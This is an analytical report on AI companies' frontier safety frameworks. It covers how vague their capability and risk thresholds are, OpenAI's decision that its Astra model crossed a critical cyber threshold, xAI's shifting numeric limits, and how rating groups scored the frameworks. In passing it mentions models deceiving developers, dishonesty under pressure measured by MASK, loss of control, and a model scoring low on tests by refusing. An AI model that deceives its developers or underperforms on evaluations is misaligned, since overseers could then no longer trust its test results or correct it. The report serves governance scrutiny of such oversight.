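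A model crosses Amazon's weapons threshold if it gives "material uplift" that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon. Observing this directly would mean watching several amateurs each build and use one, so Amazon must rely on indirect evidence, and it doesn't specify how much is enough. A model crosses the AI research threshold only if it replaces human researchers and fully automates the research, development and deployment of dangerous frontier models, so one that did 95% of the work would presumably fall short.

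These terms are loose enough that companies could disagree about whether the same result crosses a threshold. Suppose 100 biology students attempt the laboratory steps for a harmless stand-in for a known pathogen. Five succeed with an internet search alone, and 15 succeed with the model. Microsoft could reasonably call this meaningful uplift, and Anthropic could call it significant help. Amazon could reply that 15 in 100 is not reliable. G42's threshold is "enabling" an individual with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, and G42 might count a single extra success. Each company could also defend the opposite answer without contradicting its framework. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique in a newsletter that follows the companies' safety practices, similarly complains that OpenAI's biological threshold does not make clear whether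 a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, while Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools, which improve every year. If those tools include rival chatbots, a model no better than its rivals gives no material uplift by Amazon's measure, even if all of them are dangerous.

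### How OpenAI applied its own words

OpenAI's framework originally had four levels of risk. In April 2025, in the first revision since 2023, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI set these thresholds only for areas where it thought it could measure the relevant capabilities. It left nuclear threats and autonomous replication as subjects for research and moved persuasion out of the framework.

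In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The definition includes no figures for "many" or "hardened".

In 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether a model called Astra met this description. Internal evaluations and expert opinion led it to conclude that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities, as it announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After gathering more evidence, it stated in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. A company can therefore apply a vague threshold against its own product, even before it has proof.

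However, the announcement shows how much interpretation this took. OpenAI described the Critical level as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This description omits the framework's "all severity levels" and "critical systems", and slightly weakens "without human intervention". OpenAI may simply have been using plain language for a general audience. If it did use the looser reading, it chose the more cautious one, but another company could loosen or tighten such words in its own favour.

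OpenAI describes the general procedure in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to meet new laws in California and the European Union. Some tests can show that a model has not reached a new threshold, but no set of scores proves that it has. The decision is "a holistic judgment" that also draws on work by human testers, consultations with experts and the quality of the tests. Outsiders can criticize such a judgment but cannot repeat it as they could a test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, so the wording may change again.

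### What the numbers measure

Some of the published numbers give the size of a harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the version in force at the Paris deadline, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the death or severe harm of "many individuals". The 2025 version replaced "many individuals" with a figure. Under it, harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

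These figures define which harms the framework covers, but they don't limit how likely those harms may be. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. An attack that killed 500 people and caused $10 billion in damage would fall below OpenAI's definition but meet the one xAI used in 2025, which was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

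OpenAI now uses two definitions. The risks in its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, include any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. In that document, OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The dollar figures in the two documents differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The newer document also includes harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risks that OpenAI had moved out of the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

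OpenAI also sets a numerical threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level if it brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and if this faster pace continues "for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such an improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024.

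OpenAI's numerical threshold is probably the easiest to check of all the thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" and Google DeepMind's "substantially accelerating" describe much the same event without a figure. But the evidence arrives late, and OpenAI itself calls this a lagging indicator. At one generation every four weeks, the company would have produced about three generations of models in three months, perhaps before it could say that the first had crossed the threshold. OpenAI therefore offers a leading indicator as an alternative, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which has no number attached.

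Magic's cyber threshold includes a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover zero-day flaws or break critical infrastructure. It also mentions a talented computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million of computing power, has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic does not quantify that chance, and it presents these levels as illustrative. METR notes that Magic relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks and promised to develop detailed tests for each danger before deploying frontier coding models.

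Nvidia instead assigns each model a risk category based on its capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. A model could therefore move to a higher category when a customer gives it more freedom to act, even if its scores on every capability test stay the same. The categories account for context, which most capability thresholds ignore, but they are rankings and do not translate into deaths or dollars.

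A death toll, a rate of progress and the cost of a cyberattack have no common unit. OpenAI's "thousands" is larger than xAI's "hundred", but this does not show that OpenAI accepts more risk, because neither company says what probability of that harm it would accept.

### How xAI's text changed

xAI published more numbers than most of the companies, and later removed them. In the draft of 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) said that its Grok models would apply heightened safeguards to requests with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of large-scale violence. It would focus on those that could lead to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. These figures applied to a user's request and not to the model. No filter can work out from a single question how likely it is to end in a hundred deaths,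 so in practice they could do little more than explain the company's priorities.

The draft also contained limits on test scores, each written as "X%" with an example beside it. For a test of practical laboratory skills in virology, the example was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. For WMDP-Bio, which uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge, the example was 65%, and GPT-4 scored 82.2%. For the hacking benchmark Cybench, the example was 30%, and the leading model of 2024 scored 35%.

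Under most frameworks, a high score on such a test is a reason to strengthen the safeguards. xAI instead wanted safeguards that would keep Grok's score below the limit. Its example limits were strict, since existing models had already exceeded several of them. But a model can score low just by refusing to answer the test questions. xAI also allowed itself to release a model that exceeded a limit if the expected benefits outweighed the risks, for instance if the model's hacking skills would help defenders more than attackers.

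The draft applied only to models not yet in development, and xAI promised an update within three months. The *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), which xAI reissued on 20 February, still had an "X%" for the virology test, with the same example.

In its full framework, dated 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) kept the hundred deaths and the $1 billion but replaced the table of test scores with two firm limits. Before deployment, Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test that xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

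The first limit is a safeguard threshold because it measures how often refusals and filters fail. It is clear, but outsiders cannot repeat the test, which xAI has not published, and a 5% failure rate is not low if users can keep trying. The limit on dishonesty is even looser, since a model that lies in 49% of cases passes. AI Lab Watch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a capable model pursues harmful aims of its own. The objection seems fair. An honest model is easier to control, but lying under pressure in a conversation is weak evidence about whether a model would resist its developers.

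xAI also weakened its promises about emergencies. In February it wrote that, if it learned of an imminent threat, it "would immediately notify" the relevant law enforcement agencies. It would also shut down a system temporarily if leaving it running made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. In August it wrote that it "may" do these things.

On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) replaced its own definition of catastrophe with the one in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but kept its limits of 1 in 20 and 1 in 2. The new definition requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. This halves the number of people and counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but it may exclude some cyberattacks. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight,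 so an attack that a person directs with the model's help may not qualify.

xAI removed the earlier limits from the version of 30 June 2026, along with the figures for deaths and damage. xAI (2026) now says that it estimates the probability and severity of each risk, applies acceptance criteria with a margin for safety, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. It refers to thresholds and risk tiers but does not set them out. xAI does not explain in the framework why it made the change.

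xAI's description of cyber risk had become more serious in the meantime. In December it relied on basic refusals against cyber misuse, because independent tests had found its models less able at offensive hacking than a human professional. By June it wrote that frontier models could already give "meaningful uplift" in planning and carrying out cyberattacks. Nothing in the text shows that this was why xAI dropped the numbers, and the firm limits had never covered hacking anyway. The timing is still unfortunate, because readers lost the published limits just as the company acknowledged greater danger.

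### The missing probability

None of the thresholds METR quotes, and none in the OpenAI and xAI texts described here, gives a probability of severe harm that the company would accept. xAI's figures of 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 measure how often a model behaves a certain way on a test, not how likely severe harm is. Google DeepMind's "expected harm" and Magic's "substantial chance" both refer to a probability without giving a number. OpenAI associates its High biological threshold with a "significantly increased likelihood" of terror attacks, also without a number.

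*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that thresholds often depend on subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. SaferAI gave all twelve frameworks low marks on this point in its ratings study.

In their 2026 documents, both OpenAI and xAI now say that they estimate the probability as well as the severity of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If so, they are already attempting the difficult scientific part of setting a risk threshold, which makes it harder to excuse their failure to publish how much risk they would tolerate. A company might reasonably fear that a precise limit would look callous or give false authority to a poor estimate. It could address the second concern by also publishing the range of its estimates.

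Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance would also make any weakening of standards visible. xAI's frameworks support this argument, since anyone who compares them can see that the limit of 1 in 20 has been removed. A company that refers only to "acceptable" risk could change what it means by the word without changing its published text.

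## Whether the signatories did what they promised

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025, and six of those frameworks contained every element METR looks for. A company can meet the deadline with a framework that omits the pause commitment, or publish a complete one and then ignore it. Anyone can read a framework to check what it contains, but whether the company follows it only becomes visible once a model gets close to a threshold.

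### Who published a framework

Ten of the sixteen original signatories published a framework, as did two of the four that joined later, Magic and Nvidia. Most did so around the time of the Paris summit. METR's first survey, in August 2024, covered only three frameworks, and METR (2025) counted twelve the following March. Nvidia was the last to publish, since METR's earlier count of eleven listed it among the companies without a framework. The December 2025 list has the same twelve companies, so no other signatory published a framework in the nine months after March. The summit probably led some companies to publish sooner, and those that hadn't published by then seem to have felt little pressure afterwards.

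Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with only three of the nine based elsewhere (Cohere, G42 and Naver). In May 2024, the UK government highlighted that Chinese and Emirati companies were among those promising not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. But none of the three Chinese signatories and only one of the two Emirati signatories has a framework on METR's list.

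METR names six signatories that had published nothing of the kind: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two of the missing eight, IBM and Samsung, are disputed because each published something. IBM summarized its existing AI governance practices but didn't include a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other device instead of in a data centre.

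IBM's document is hard to count as the promised framework, which was supposed to be "focused on severe risks". Samsung has a better excuse, because the commitments apply only to frontier AI, and a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to match the most advanced models. If Samsung builds nothing more capable, it may have no severe risks to set thresholds for. But then it is unclear why Samsung signed, and it could easily have said publicly that it had no frontier models and would publish thresholds if that changed.

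METR's count is also generous in including xAI's draft, which applied only to models xAI had not yet begun to develop, and Cohere's framework, which deals mostly with everyday harms. METR says that listing a document is not an endorsement of its contents.

### Mistral and the Chinese signatories

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that Mistral and Zhipu had still not published a framework sixteen months after the deadline, and urges both to do so. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, can presumably afford to write one. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, according to an assessment of one of its models by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models.

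Sources disagree on whether Z.ai published a framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025) marked the framework as published in November 2025, with implementation in progress. In December, METR's list did not include one, and the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported only that the company had said it was developing a plan for existential risk. The Institute changed Z.ai's entry to "not published" in 2026. The mistake may have come from the company. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, signatories chose the description that best fitted their own framework, from options that closely match the labels the Institute later used. Z.ai may have had an internal document in mind.

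Z.ai's failure to publish does not seem to come from indifference among its leaders. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter of October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. No corporate leader at the other eight companies in the 2026 index had signed it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized Z.ai for leaving its strategy on extreme risks to the Chinese government. Chinese rules do require AI providers to remove unlawful content and to report both that content and misuse by users to the authorities. But these rules mainly control information, and a company could follow them fully without setting a limit on how much help its AI may give with a biological weapon.

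MiniMax and 01.ai signed the Seoul commitments but had no framework on METR's list in December 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which never signed, had none in the Institute's 2026 index either. Judging by these companies, signing has made no visible difference to whether a Chinese developer publishes a framework.

Mistral's position is odder, because it has since accepted more precise obligations by signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. METR quotes the Code as requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. If Mistral is following the Code, it should already have something close to the thresholds it promised in Seoul, and it would have little excuse for not publishing them. However, signing the Code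 does not prove that Mistral has defined the tiers.

### Which promised elements the frameworks contain

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors technology companies, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker online on 10 February 2025, the day of the deadline. The tracker gave each of the sixteen original signatories a single grade for the quality of its written commitments and, where there was evidence, for whether it had carried them out.

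Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project called all the companies' risk thresholds vague and incomplete, naming OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. It credited many companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with specifically addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks, models acting autonomously and models deceiving their developers.

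The tracker's author was disappointed with the results but warned readers, "Don't take the grades too seriously", calling them "one opinionated take" and inviting corrections. The warning is sensible, because a grader has to judge how much a missing pause commitment should count against a good list of risks, and another grader could easily have moved a company up or down a grade. Checking whether a company has published a document at all involves much less discretion.

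*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, breaks down the tracker's findings further. Six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partially complied and six had fallen short. The last group is probably IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, the six original signatories without a published framework for severe risks on METR's list. Meta and xAI had both published something, so they are presumably among the four that partially complied.

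The Midas Project found vague thresholds at every company, yet six companies had apparently fulfilled every component. It must have counted a vague threshold as a threshold when checking for completeness, and criticized the vagueness separately.

METR's December 2025 comparison of the twelve frameworks gives more detail about what is missing. It checks for nine elements but does not grade the frameworks. The table lists seven of these elements beside the Seoul paragraphs they most resemble.

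| Element | Seoul paragraph | Frameworks with it, of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of evaluations | I | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Capability thresholds | II | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | III | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | III | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | IV | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | IV | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
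| Accountability | VI to VIII | 12 | None |

Six frameworks have all seven elements and the two not shown, which are efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing and a process for updating the framework. The six are from Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They cannot be the same six companies that satisfied The Midas Project, because its report named Meta among those that fell short. METR and The Midas Project read the frameworks ten months apart, and some companies had revised theirs in between. The two organizations also used different checklists. METR's nine elements do not include some of the promises in paragraph II, such as explaining how the company decided on its thresholds and giving specific examples of intolerable risk.

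The most serious gaps concern the pause commitment, whose words "not to develop or deploy" most naturally mean that a company will do neither. Cohere has no conditions for halting either one. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions for halting deployment but not development, so they could keep training a model they considered too dangerous to release and use it internally, and someone could still steal the weights. Magic and Nvidia have conditions for halting development but not deployment. This matters less for a new model, because a company that stops building it will have nothing to deploy, but the frameworks don't specify what happens if the company discovers the danger after training is complete.

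A framework can also include an element in a heavily qualified form, and a reader who only checks whether the element is present would still give the company full credit. In the framework it published for the Paris deadline, Meta promised to protect a dangerous model from theft only as far as this was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Google wrote in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones, reasoning that some safeguards do society much less good if competitors release equally capable models without them. This is a fair point about the benefits of safeguards, but the Seoul text contains no exception for companies whose competitors behave worse.

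### What counts as fulfilling the promise

How many companies kept their promise depends on how strictly one reads the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Any published threshold satisfies a lenient reading, but a strict reading requires that someone outside the company be able to tell when a model has crossed it.

The wording of the commitments supports the lenient reading. The companies did not promise numbers, public tests or outside verification, so critics who demand these are holding them to a promise they never made. Vague thresholds can also work in practice, as OpenAI showed when it decided that Astra had crossed one. Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. Publishing the exact laboratory tasks in their biological tests might help attackers, and paragraph VII allows companies to withhold information that would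 increase risk.

Supporters of the strict reading can reply that the sentence about assessing breaches is the only condition on the form of a threshold, so it ought to exclude something. It would exclude nothing if a company's own opinion were enough to establish whether a threshold had been breached. A company could then set its threshold at "unreasonable danger" and declare the danger from its newest model reasonable. The promise to publish would also have little point. A company can use a threshold without publishing it, but publication lets other people hold the company to it, and accountability is one of the three outcomes that the signatories may not revise.

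The strict reading goes too far if it requires that outsiders be able to settle the matter alone, since they rarely have access to an unreleased model or to all of the company's test results. That requirement would also rule out risk thresholds, the best kind in principle, because outsiders cannot check the estimates. Yet it would allow xAI's old limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted questions once outsiders had the test, even though that limit was much less closely related to actual harm.

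A fairer test is whether an independent expert who saw all the company's evidence in confidence could tell from the published wording, and not just from her own opinion, whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's threshold of automating an entry-level researcher's job comes close to passing, as does Meta's scenario of an automated break-in to a corporate network. Microsoft's "meaningful uplift" fails, because two such experts could reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Companies could repair many thresholds like this by stating what result would count as a breach, without inventing a probability of catastrophe.

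By this standard, most companies with capability thresholds have kept part of the promise, because the same framework often contains both a threshold that an expert could apply and one that she could not. Even on the lenient reading, the eight signatories that published no framework for severe risks did not keep the promise, unless they can show that they have no frontier models. It is also hard to say that Cohere and Naver kept it, since METR quotes no threshold of any kind from their frameworks. Nvidia could argue that its risk categories are thresholds based on "other relevant risk factors".

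Nobody has the authority to decide which reading is correct. In July 2025, a member of the British parliament asked what the government was doing to make signatories honour their commitments. Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, replied that it expected them "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was discussing the frameworks with all major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She mentioned no penalty for companies that had published nothing, and did not say what a published threshold had to contain.

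## How raters scored the thresholds

Nobody has the authority to rule on whether a company kept its Seoul commitments, but several non-profit organizations have graded the companies' safety frameworks. SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against a long list of criteria and gave them almost no marks for stating how much risk the company accepts. The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts for letter grades, and the best was a B-. The raters mostly agree on which companies are ahead, but much less on how good the thresholds are. One company's score for its risk tolerance fell by more than three quarters although the relevant wording hardly changed.

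### SaferAI's method

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks as they stood in October 2025. It gave credit only for what a company had written in its framework. SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, had also counted research papers and reports on individual models, which could favour large companies that publish a lot. But the stricter rule can leave out relevant work. Anthropic published experiments in 2022 in which testers searched a model for unforeseen dangers, but it scores 0% for identifying unknown risks, apparently because its framework contains no promise to continue such searches.

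The study's 65 criteria come from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which pairs capability thresholds with safeguard thresholds and borrows from nuclear power and aviation. Three of the study's four authors also worked on that proposal, so they are grading companies against their own idea of good practice. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Most of the criteria about thresholds are in risk analysis and evaluation.

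Each criterion has a checklist. To earn marks for a risk tolerance expressed in words, for example, a company must state the most risk it will accept in each area, which it may do by describing a scenario. The scorers then choose one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the subject, 50% if it covers it moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A company scores higher for saying it "will" do something than for saying it "may consider" it.

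One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the scorers had treated every company alike. Scoring 12 frameworks on 65 criteria took 780 judgements, and the team published its reasons for each one, along with suggestions for improvement. These run to more than 100,000 words, or about 130 per judgement.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an "aspirational benchmark" that no AI company was likely to meet. They don't measure the share of its risks that a company has dealt with. A company that adopted all the best provisions found among its peers would score only 51%.

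These scores reflect policies as of late 2025, so they do not cover version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, or xAI's two later revisions. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Scores on the threshold criteria

The table shows each company's overall score and its marks on three of the threshold criteria. A company earns marks in the fourth column if it gives a numeric probability for a harm, even if it describes the harm itself in words.

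| Company | Overall | Tolerance in words | Tolerance with a probability | Numeric capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
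| Nvidia | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Meta has the best score for a risk tolerance stated in words because it lists the "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" in each area of risk. This score is generous, since Meta does not state how much risk of those outcomes it would accept. Taken literally, the list implies a tolerance of zero, which no developer could guarantee. Google DeepMind gets only 10% because it refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". It also declines to set any explicit limit on acceptable risk from models that might undermine human control, because it considers its levels for them exploratory.

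No company scores more than 10% for attaching a probability to its risk tolerance. OpenAI gets 10% for putting figures on severe harm. Meta also gets 10% for saying it hopes that publishing its approach will encourage research on quantifying risks, which seems a much smaller achievement.

Another criterion is whether a company states its risk tolerance entirely in numbers, as the product of severity and probability. All twelve companies score 0%. This wording is slightly unfortunate, because a product alone cannot distinguish a likely small harm from an unlikely catastrophe. SaferAI's own example of a good tolerance gives the two numbers separately.

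Companies score slightly higher on numeric capability thresholds, with four receiving 25%. Stelling and colleagues single out OpenAI's limit on self-improvement. Meta scores 0% even though it gives a figure, a month of expert work, perhaps because the scorers thought one number in one scenario was not enough to earn credit.

For safeguards against misuse, no company scores above 10% on numeric thresholds. Stelling and colleagues looked for limits such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. xAI sets a limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted questions, but they classed this as a sign of risk rather than a measure of protection, so xAI received credit for it under capability thresholds instead. For security, only one company besides Google DeepMind scores above zero. Google DeepMind gets 50% because it ties its capability levels to security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute.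 RAND's levels are numbered ranks rather than measurements, so this is a loose use of "numeric".

Companies score lowest on how they decide how much risk to tolerate. One criterion is whether a company consults the public or seeks guidance from regulators, and another is whether it justifies accepting more risk than other industries do. Google DeepMind gets 10% on the first for drawing on research and on information shared through industry forums. Every other mark on both criteria is 0%. The scorers quote xAI's statement that Grok is open to public scrutiny on the social network X, but give it no credit as public consultation. This is reasonable, because watching people use a chatbot does not reveal how much risk they would accept.

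These zeros matter more than the missing numbers in one respect, because the companies promised in Seoul to explain how they arrived at their thresholds but didn't promise numbers. A company can describe whom it consulted without solving any scientific problem.

### Why xAI fell from 57% to 13%

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute published scores for five companies, using SaferAI's criteria almost word for word and with the same weights. It gave xAI 57% for setting a risk tolerance, far more than Meta (24%), OpenAI (16%), Anthropic (7%) and Google DeepMind (3%). SaferAI's later paper gives xAI 13%.

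| Criterion | July 2025 sheet | SaferAI's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance in words | 90% | 50% |
| Tolerance with a probability | 75% | 0% |
| Tolerance entirely in numbers | 50% | 0% |
| Process for setting the tolerance | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted score | 57% | 13% |

xAI did change its framework in between. The sheet came out a month before xAI's full version of 20 August 2025, so it must have rated the draft. However, the passages that bear on risk tolerance are nearly the same in both, including the phrase "non-trivial risk" and the figures for deaths and damage. Stelling and colleagues list the scores that xAI lowered by revising its text, such as those for outside testing of safeguards and for sharing information with other bodies. Risk tolerance is not on the list.

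The criteria also changed. In the July sheet, companies were scored on whether they had defined a tolerance for "most" risks, but the paper's criterion covers all risks. This could explain part of xAI's drop on tolerance in words, because xAI had figures for misuse but none for loss of control, the other main risk it covers. But the change applied to every company, and the others' scores barely moved. Anthropic stayed at 7% and OpenAI at 16%, while Meta slipped from 24% to 22%.

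The remaining explanation, the scorers' judgement, probably accounts for most of the fall. Each of the first three criteria makes up about 27% of the score for setting a tolerance, so the drop on the non-numeric criterion lowered that score by about 11 points for xAI, and the drops on the two numeric criteria lowered it by 33. Both versions of the numeric criteria require a probability. In the paper, xAI gets 0% on them because it never quantified "non-trivial", and it had not done so in the draft either. The earlier marks of 75% and 50% look like mistakes that a later check corrected, but the sheet includes no reasons or scorers' names, so this is not certain.

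The new marks aren't perfectly consistent. OpenAI gets 10% on the second criterion for quantifying severity without giving a probability, while xAI gets 0% for doing the same. With 10% there as well, xAI would have scored 16% for its tolerance, the same as OpenAI.

xAI kept its figures for deaths and damage, in one form or another, until June 2026, although a reader comparing only the headline scores would conclude that it had abandoned most of its risk tolerance in the second half of 2025. Other companies' scores can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's mark for capability thresholds stated in words fell from 90% in the sheet to 50% in the paper, even though its framework had not changed since April.

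### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. They then gave the evidence to a panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who had called for interoperable thresholds at the time of the Seoul summit.

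Panel members grade the domains that match their expertise, using absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against one another. Each member decides how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. This method lets the panel consider things a checklist would miss, but readers cannot tell how many marks a company lost for having no numbers, or whether the experts disagreed.

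In the safety frameworks domain, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. xAI received a D, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The last four have no published framework, yet two of them avoided an F. The Institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulations. But DeepSeek operates under the same regulations, so the panel must have given Z.ai and Alibaba credit for something else.

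The Institute reports that the published frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", a milder judgment than SaferAI's rows of zeros. Its recommendations are firmer. It asks Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

The Institute finds that xAI has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, and says this makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". This seems too harsh on the two limits xAI still had at the evidence cut-off, since xAI had written both as conditions for deployment. But xAI removed them on 30 June, after the cut-off, so xAI's D grade applies to a framework with more numerical limits than the current one.

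Between the Winter 2025 edition and July 2026, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, OpenAI's fell from C+ to C and xAI's fell from D to F, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's did not change. Because the overall grades also cover privacy, whistleblowing and, for the first time in 2026, military use of AI, they are not good evidence that any company's thresholds became better or worse.

### Why the raters disagree

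The raters disagree most clearly about how Meta compares with Google DeepMind. SaferAI scores Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of the leading developers, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% overall.

They attribute the disagreement to the raters measuring different things. AI Lab Watch rates all of a company's safety practices, including its framework, while SaferAI rates only the framework document. Meta's document is better than Google DeepMind's in some respects. It sets out scenarios in which Meta's models could cause a catastrophe, which helps it score 41% for risk modelling, compared with Google DeepMind's 13%. It also makes more detailed promises about monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind more often writes that it "may" do something. A company with a large safety team can still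 write an evasive framework, so both scores could be right.

The explanation works less well for the Future of Life Institute. Its overall index is broad, but its safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, so only the grading is separate. Its panel nevertheless scored Google DeepMind slightly above Meta in that domain. Timing may be part of the reason, since both companies published fuller frameworks before June 2026. The rest is presumably due to how the panel weighed the evidence.

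Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is too small to support much interpretation. SaferAI's paper lists two different scores for Meta's commitment to halt development, 75% in an appendix and 50% in the written reasons for Meta's scores. That difference changes Meta's overall score by about 0.8 points. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between 25% and 50% is not always sharp and that reasonable evaluators might disagree. They published their reasons, so a reader who disagrees can change a score and recalculate the total.

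The raters also differ in what they regard as good. SaferAI gives Anthropic's framework 34%, which would be a fail in most exams, while the Institute gives the framework's successor a B-. SaferAI compares the companies with industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. The Institute's experts also apply an absolute standard, but they are free to decide how demanding it should be. The Midas Project used yet another standard when it gave Anthropic a single grade, a B-, for all its Seoul promises.

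SaferAI and the Institute ranked the five companies they both rated in the same order, except for Meta and Google DeepMind. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters used the same list of indicators and overlapping evidence. The Institute also takes some of its material on safety research from AI Lab Watch. If SaferAI's criteria omit something important about thresholds, the Institute's panel could easily miss it too.

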